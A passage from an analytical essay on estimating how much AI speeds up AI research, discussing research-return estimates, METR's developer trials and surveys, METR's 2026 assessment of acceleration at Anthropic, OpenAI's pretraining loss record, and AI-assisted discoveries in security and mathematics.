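- If four times as many people search four times as fast, they finish in six months. The cycle takes two and a half years, and the average multiplier is 1.6.
- If they duplicate one another's work and search only twice as fast, they need a year. The cycle takes three years, and the average multiplier is 1.33.
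- If the next breakthrough depends on something they can't hurry, such as a new kind of chip, the cycle still takes four years and the average multiplier stays at 1.

The company's multiplier in the second year is 3 in all three cases, so measuring it then would not help to tell them apart.

The uneven speedup is plausible, though real research doesn't divide so neatly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. For example, if a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, further tuning can at most double its speed.

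### Estimating returns from past research

Economists usually compare the growth of research effort with the growth of its results, rather than counting breakthroughs. They do this to estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles once.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, American total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. Research effort grew by 5.15% a year, so r was about 0.27.

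However, r alone doesn't determine the multiplier. In the growth equation behind most takeoff models, r is the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The immediate effect of more effort depends only on λ. If r is 0.27, λ could be 1 and β 3.7, in which case ten times the effort makes progress ten times as fast. But λ could equally be 0.3 and β 1.1, in which case ten times the effort only doubles the pace.

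Separating the two requires periods in which effort and efficiency moved differently, and such periods are rare. In the American data, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. Their estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Within one standard error, ten times the effort could speed up progress by anywhere from 3 to 140 times. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. They conclude only that anyone who believes research raises productivity has to rely on other evidence.

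The result was clearer for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers publish both its strength and the number of tests they run each day. The estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.83 for r, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. Dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. The two values of r fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but 0.83 is too close to 1 to rule out a true value above it.

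A single jump in 2020, when adding a neural network almost doubled Stockfish's efficiency, complicates even this fit. Erdil and colleagues chose a formula that allows for rare jumps, then tested it by fitting it to the first 80% of the data and predicting the rest. They deliberately set the cut-off to include the 2020 jump in the first part, because the formula left almost no room for large jumps when fitted without it. A forecaster in 2019 would have had to fit the formula without that jump.

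### Poor measures of effort

Research effort is also hard to measure. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose figures on American research Erdil and colleagues used, hoped to include the falling price of light in their study. They gave up because the price depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out how to count it all.

AI has the same problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of the network and owe much to computer vision research. Counting only language papers misses that work, but adding all vision papers would include many that never helped language models. Leaving out universities probably makes r look too low, because research effort has grown more slowly there than at AI companies.

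Rapid progress may also attract researchers as well as result from their work, because companies put more people into areas that look promising. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research, such as an arbitrary change in funding rules. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and found none.

Different assumptions can therefore produce very different answers from similar data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of how new ideas depend on research effort and on existing knowledge. In one set of estimates for the OECD countries, the exponent on existing knowledge ranges from 0.02 to 0.90, so β ranges from 0.98 to 0.10. If λ is 0.3, r would range from 0.3 to 3.

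### Results from different fields

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four areas of software closer to AI.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
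| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Each row has only one figure for progress, the average growth over the whole period, so the data can't show whether the equation fits. Effort is the number of people who wrote papers that a database had filed under the topic. The two-year figure for logic programs is rougher still. It was inferred from the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance and a paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

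Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies partly on the computer vision estimate to argue that r is probably above 1. The range in that row allows very different outcomes. Suppose, as in Forethought's illustration, that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. In Forethought's simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. A thousandfold improvement would then take about five months at the central estimate, three months at the top of the range and 22 months at the bottom.

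Forecasters' values for r range from Davidson's recent 1.2 to about 4 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2. Their own value would fall to 2.3 if people needed ten years instead of five to take AI from matching the median human researcher to matching the best one. They say their values are usually higher than Davidson's because they give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI's abilities, which measures of efficiency don't capture.

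All of these fields are doubtful proxies for general AI research. A system that recognises images with less computation isn't necessarily closer to choosing good experiments or managing a long project. The reinforcement learning figure also covers only four years. But returns need not be lower for general ability, because a narrow field might run out of good ideas sooner. Some of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's study did so when they reached their theoretical limits.

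Measuring intelligence instead of efficiency could raise or lower r. Forethought argues that new capabilities have mattered more than doing old tasks with less compute, so estimates of r from efficiency data are too low. Ho and Whitfill suggest intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. They add that a much more intelligent researcher could be worth far more than a larger number of ordinary ones, which would raise it.

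### Everything grew at once

Figures from AI companies avoid some of these problems but introduce another. Ho and Whitfill used data from OpenAI after late 2022, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year. They assumed that software efficiency tripled each year and that compute accounted for two thirds of research spending. These numbers give an r of about 0.96.

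But that is the return when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, a Cobb–Douglas function with the same shares reduces the effective return to a third, or about 0.3. The same adjustment brings Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly warns that crediting all progress to researchers' thinking will exaggerate the case for self-sustaining acceleration if experiments also contributed.

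The figures that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects show how many things grew together.

| What grew | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold |
| AI computing capacity worldwide | 3.3-fold |
| Compute used to train notable models | 4- to 5-fold |
| AI companies' revenue | 3-fold |
| Efficiency of pretraining algorithms | 3-fold |

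Spending on data probably rose too, but there are few public estimates. The efficiency figure is also disputed. One recent estimate, which covers the whole training process, is that efficiency grew tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs tripled each year, r would be 2.1 instead of 1. Inputs may also have started to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

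A simplified case shows why such data can't determine the multiplier. Suppose labour, experiment compute and software efficiency all triple every year, and the pace of progress is proportional to combined effort. The three explanations in the table fit this history equally well.

| Explanation of past progress | Share of labour in research effort | Effect of ten times the labour on the same chips |
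|---|---|---|
| Only labour mattered | 100% | 10 times as fast |
| Labour and compute mattered equally | 50% | 3.2 times as fast |
| Only compute mattered | 0% | No faster |

More years of the same kind of growth would not help choose between them. METR attributes Anthropic's recent acceleration mainly to AI, but this also depends on separating AI's contribution from that of growth in compute and staff.

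Some apparent software progress may depend on compute in a less visible way. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. When a company gets more chips, the same researchers can therefore discover methods they could not have tested before.

It is also unclear why so many past innovations work best at large scale. Good algorithms may need a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises another possibility, that researchers looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more chips. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds of methods and find more than the historical record suggests.

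No past period shows what happens when research labour multiplies and everything else stays the same. A company that raises more money usually buys chips and hires people at the same time, and good researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips. Hiring is also slow. A company whose staff grew 2.5-fold a year would take 3.7 years to increase it thirtyfold, and by then it would have about 84 times as many chips if its supply grew at the worldwide rate. Later recruits might also be less able than earlier ones, whereas copies of an AI system would all be equally good.

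### The nearest natural experiments

Stockfish comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because the number of tests rose and fell without closely following the program's efficiency. With Erdil and colleagues' estimate of λ, doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster. But running more tests requires more computing power as well as more ideas to try, so this may be better evidence about experiment compute than about labour. People may also contribute more when the program is improving quickly.

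Changes in the price of chips relative to wages offer another opportunity, but Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from them pointed in opposite directions.

Universities offer a third comparison, since they have many researchers but far fewer chips than companies. Ho and Whitfill note that the academic share of notable AI models has fallen while companies' share of large computing clusters has grown. We would expect this if labour can't easily replace compute, but the evidence is weak because companies have also hired many academics, and a university team can invent a method that only a company can afford to turn into a notable model.

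Unlike the other cases, the NanoGPT speedrun holds hardware and training text fixed. But nobody controlled how many people took part or how hard they worked, so the speedrun can't show how progress responds to more labour.

Experiments would be more informative than past progress. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomising labour as well, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If a manager expected progress to be 46% faster with twice the staff and 100% faster with twice both, the answers would imply a labour exponent of 0.55, the same as in Greenblatt's formula.

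Even a good experiment might only double a team's staff or halve its chips, while a takeoff forecast concerns increases of thirtyfold or more. The growth equation was originally meant for whole economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

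### What forecasters use in place of history

Forecasters have no suitable precedent, so they rely on surveys and their own judgement. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say their takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

More formal models often depend on similar guesses. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's forecast objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The concern is reasonable, though writing the guesses down at least lets others replace them.

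Estimates of one such input, the importance of compute, differ widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal Twitter poll in which 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, which corresponds to a compute exponent between 0.08 and 0.30. Ho and Whitfill's exponent, based on companies' spending, is 0.67. The table shows what each value implies for researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips.

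| Basis for the compute exponent | Exponent | Progress multiplier | Time for five years of human-only work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending | 0.67 | 3.1 | 20 months |
| Greenblatt's judgement | 0.45 | 6.5 | 9 months |
| Twitter poll, upper end | 0.30 | 11 | 6 months |
| Twitter poll, lower end | 0.08 | 23 | 3 months |

The poll is weak evidence about leading companies, because people who need little compute in their own work will say that more wouldn't help much. Spending shares are a better guide only if companies divide their money between staff and chips efficiently.

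Dates are uncertain because forecasters have to estimate both the multiplier and the human-only time it divides. Suppose a forecaster expects a step to take one year, and the 80% interval for each estimate extends a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the 80% interval for the calendar time runs from two and a half months to 4.7 years.

The two errors are probably correlated. If the remaining work needs more breakthroughs than the forecaster expected, people would take longer to do it, and AI that is mainly good at optimisation would speed it up less. If the two errors always occurred together, the interval would run from six weeks to nine years. The step could then easily finish eight years later than expected, but at most a year earlier.

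## What has been measured since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have been replacing some of these guesses with measurements. The results range from a 19% slowdown for individual programmers to a twelvefold self-reported productivity gain among Anthropic staff. Better AI explains part of that range, and differences in what people measured explain much of the rest.

### Timing developers with and without AI

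The best-known trial is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which METR ran with 16 programmers who already knew their projects well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and those tasks took 19% longer. METR later estimated that the programmers had misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

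AI-written code may have needed a lot of repair. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a test in which an AI agent attempted a few of the same tasks alone. Its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. The problem persisted with newer agents. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests in a standard coding benchmark.

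METR ran another trial in late 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data on how AI speeds up developers. By then the design no longer worked well, because it requires developers to do some of their tasks without AI and many no longer wanted to. They could also leave out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to three hours and the other five to nine. AI saves her 40% of her time overall. If she leaves the first five out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

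Even without such withholding, it is unclear which tasks to compare, because people who have AI take on work they would never have done by hand. METR thinks the tasks in both of its trials probably fell between the old mix of work and the new one. It also expects such trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. As a possible substitute, METR has tried to estimate an upper limit on the time AI saves, using 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent.

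### Surveys of speed and value

Surveys are cheaper, and researchers can run them inside AI companies, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers ask. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers with AI (value). For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days of work on something that hardly matters to her project.

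The median answer for speed was 3. For value, three versions of the question gave medians between 1.4 and 2. METR considers value closer to what matters for research progress, but people find it harder to judge. One version asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and another asked what fraction of that value they would have delivered in the month without AI. Someone whose value had doubled should answer "two months" and "one half", but the typical answers to the two questions didn't match. METR also expected respondents to say that replacing AI would take more copies of themselves than extra months, because copies have to coordinate, but found no clear sign of this. Many respondents were probably translating a general impression into a number.

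On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The trial in which developers were slower with AI took place close to March 2025. The survey had different participants and was about value instead of time, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to discount the survey.

METR found other reasons for doubt when it looked at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample is also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

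Staff at Anthropic have reported much larger gains, and their estimates have risen with each generation of models. According to *wunan's shortform*, the company's heaviest AI users reported a median gain of 2 and a mean above 3 with Claude Opus 4.5. The fourfold estimate for Claude Mythos Preview came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. It is a geometric mean, which is less affected by very high answers than an ordinary average is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026 users of the most capable internal model put their gain at about 12, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

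| Model in use | Self-reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), above 3 (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 (geometric mean) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 (average) |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 (average) |

A gain of 12 would mean that a month's work would have taken a year without AI. METR counts these answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), respondents put little effort into them, and one person working faster does not mean the whole company speeds up equally. In its May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

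The company changed how it summarised the answers, and probably who answered, between reporting 2 and reporting 12, so a bias in the answers may not cancel out when the two numbers are compared. In the 2025 trial, programmers thought they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce 12 to 8, but nobody has measured the error with current models.

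### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure a whole company's progress. METR did this for Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

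METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency gains, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and counts of merged code. It also held about 15 interviews with important staff. The topics were agreed beforehand and excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. According to thezvi, METR considered the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with it to be the company's best-informed people on this question.

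The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company made as much progress on benchmarks as it had in the previous two.

METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval for the AECI, which covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores, not whether the scores measure the right thing. METR's staff disagreed about the estimate, and the doubling is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

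METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and that fully autonomous research contributes less, although there are signs that this will change soon.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The company kept adding chips, and the added compute contributed to progress both before and during the acceleration. More compute for experiments, more staff or a few good human ideas could still account for some of the acceleration that METR does not attribute to AI.

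These figures are speedups over a past rate. They can be converted into a progress multiplier by assuming that software supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, as Greenblatt does, that compute has kept growing at its old rate, and that AI gave no help in the earlier period. If the overall rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. The table gives the result for METR's central estimate and for the two values METR would not find surprising.

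| Overall progress relative to the old rate | The same without AI | Software progress relative to the old rate | The same without AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.09 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

If AI had already made software progress 10% faster in the earlier period, the middle value would be about 2.1. thezvi considers the findings several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the multiplier in that scenario is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so a value of about 2 in October 2026 looks closer to on schedule, or slightly behind.

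### How far to trust the assessment

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions and say that they depended on removed material. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR says that even with the full evidence, several interpretations were plausible, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine the evidence into one picture.

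Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

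The hidden evidence changed people's minds, which is some indirect reason to take it seriously. METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, because diminishing returns should slow research down unless its inputs grow quickly. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train for, so it may exaggerate how much models have improved at open-ended work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to a normal pace. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes risen more slowly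 than the models' practical effects.

The choice of comparison period matters because Epoch AI's trend study found that progress in the field sped up around April 2024, almost exactly when METR's comparison period begins. Doubling the pace of those months implies faster progress now than doubling the pace of 2023 would, unless Anthropic was late to benefit from the change.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress within twelve months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it has little confidence in its current view.

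### A step or a steeper slope

A company can make two years of progress in one year either because it now progresses faster or because it made one large jump. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, and in spring 2026 the evidence was not enough to tell which was correct.

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above, within the normal error. Because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, its score is little evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving, though some readers took it as a return to the old trend.

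*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos release, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had interviewed the researchers involved and confirmed that they made the advances behind the jump without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. If the company is right, the jump is evidence of a breakthrough but provides almost no evidence about the progress multiplier.

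The table compares a single jump of 5.8 points with a lasting rise, starting in October 2025, to 1.9 times the old rate. Each entry shows how many points above the old trend the best model should be.

| Date | Single jump in April 2026 | Lasting rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

Mythos Preview fits both explanations, which can be told apart only with models from the following months. METR had access to several of these that the public did not. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding new internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. A single jump would have made the year's progress only about 1.4 times the old rate, just below the bottom of METR's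 95% interval.

The results from the internal models therefore suggest a lasting change, but they cover only a few months, and two or three separate jumps in quick succession would look much the same. If each jump came from a separate discovery, the pace would last only as long as the discoveries continued.

The finding also applies to a single company, and a whole field can grow differently from its parts. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. Sales at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of sales.

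### OpenAI's pretraining record

The pretraining loss record OpenAI published later in November suggests a much sharper change. By Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's figures, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to emerge once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began to solve famous mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

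The measurement has weaknesses. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI calculates the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. The company admits that the sample is small. Some readers suspect that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this.

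A small error in the early part of the record would have a large effect on the ratio, because the old rate was so close to zero. If the loss had really been falling by 0.032 a year instead of 0.022, the acceleration would be about fivefold, and if it had been falling by 0.012, the acceleration would be about thirteenfold.

A sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI and a doubling at Anthropic could both be correct, even if the two companies were advancing at exactly the same speed. The AECI scores finished models, while loss covers only pretraining, which contributed little to OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. If pretraining supplied a fraction p of earlier progress and only pretraining then became seven times as fast, overall progress would rise to

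7p + (1 − p) = 1 + 6p

times its old rate. This equals 2 if p is one sixth. The sum assumes that equal falls in loss are worth equal amounts of capability, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but a modest share for pretraining is enough to reconcile the numbers.

The causes may differ as well. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. By this account, OpenAI's researchers would have achieved much of the acceleration without AI, so seven is not an estimate of the company's multiplier.

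### Discoveries on the public record

Outsiders can count published discoveries even though they can't inspect most of what AI companies do. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026.

They found the clearest change in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table lists four of their series. The yearly rate for 2026 is the partial count scaled up to a full year.

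| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to the date given | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Share marked as involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

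The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft leave it unclear how much of the rise there is due to AI, because many finders may not mention using it. The counts also overstate the gain in useful discoveries, because the number of more serious flaws has generally risen less. Across all software, the number of catalogued flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to use rose by 10%, though attacks often come months later.

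Searching for flaws may also be an unusually favourable case. Programs contain many old mistakes, and a thorough search tool may find a lot of them quickly. That could make discovery very fast for a year or two without implying a lasting change in its pace.

Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv in July 2026, up from 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. Because paper counts don't measure the value of the results, they also examined well-known lists of open problems. Mathematicians had settled 13 of Ben Green's 100 problems between 2019 and 2025, or slightly fewer than two a year. By August 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had settled two more and half of another. If all three count as full solutions, the old rate would produce at least that many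 in the same period about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence of a change.

The lack of a clear acceleration in the optimisation records seems hard to reconcile with METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Besides secrecy, one possible reason METR mentions is that Anthropic deliberately made its public model, Claude Fable 5, less effective at work on frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. Volunteers in a public speedrun may therefore lack the help that the company's own researchers have.

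Some optimisations that companies have announced also sound larger than they are. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve had sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. This reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that code accounted for a small part of the total (an example of Amdahl's law).

### The results of autumn 2026

The August review's coverage of mathematics is already largely out of date. The Clay Mathematics Institute published a list of seven prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the review. In September, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. METR quotes Anthropic's account that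 this work began when an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. At a rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of two within three months would be about one in 20,000.

AI also produced new results about algorithms. According to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. This makes it harder to argue that AI can only recombine known ideas, which the experiments on machine learning research seemed to suggest.

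The same day, OpenAI published ways to multiply whole numbers and to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Many experts had thought this impossible for multiplication. In late November, OpenAI showed that the fastest possible Fourier transform in the standard model of computation takes about n times the square root of log n steps. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited an AI model with the main ideas.

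These results might not show up in the optimisation records. The new Fourier method would save at most a factor of the square root of log n, which is about 4.5 for a million data points, and fixed overheads could easily cancel that out. Like the matrix multiplication record, these results advance what people know about computation, but they may take years to make any program faster.

A computer can also check these discoveries. OpenAI released several of the proofs in a form that software verifies line by line, so an AI system can explore many approaches and easily discard the failures, which is rarely possible with new training methods. Cunningham and Rush make a similar point about their own data. Single-number measures of discovery usually come from problems whose answers are easy to verify.

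Pachocki nevertheless thinks progress in mathematics may be a preview of progress in AI research. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Solutions to long-standing questions then arrived one after another. He notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and expects AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If research ability crosses a similar threshold, the multiplier could rise abruptly even though the loss falls smoothly, and a value of about 2 measured in October 2026 would soon be out of date.
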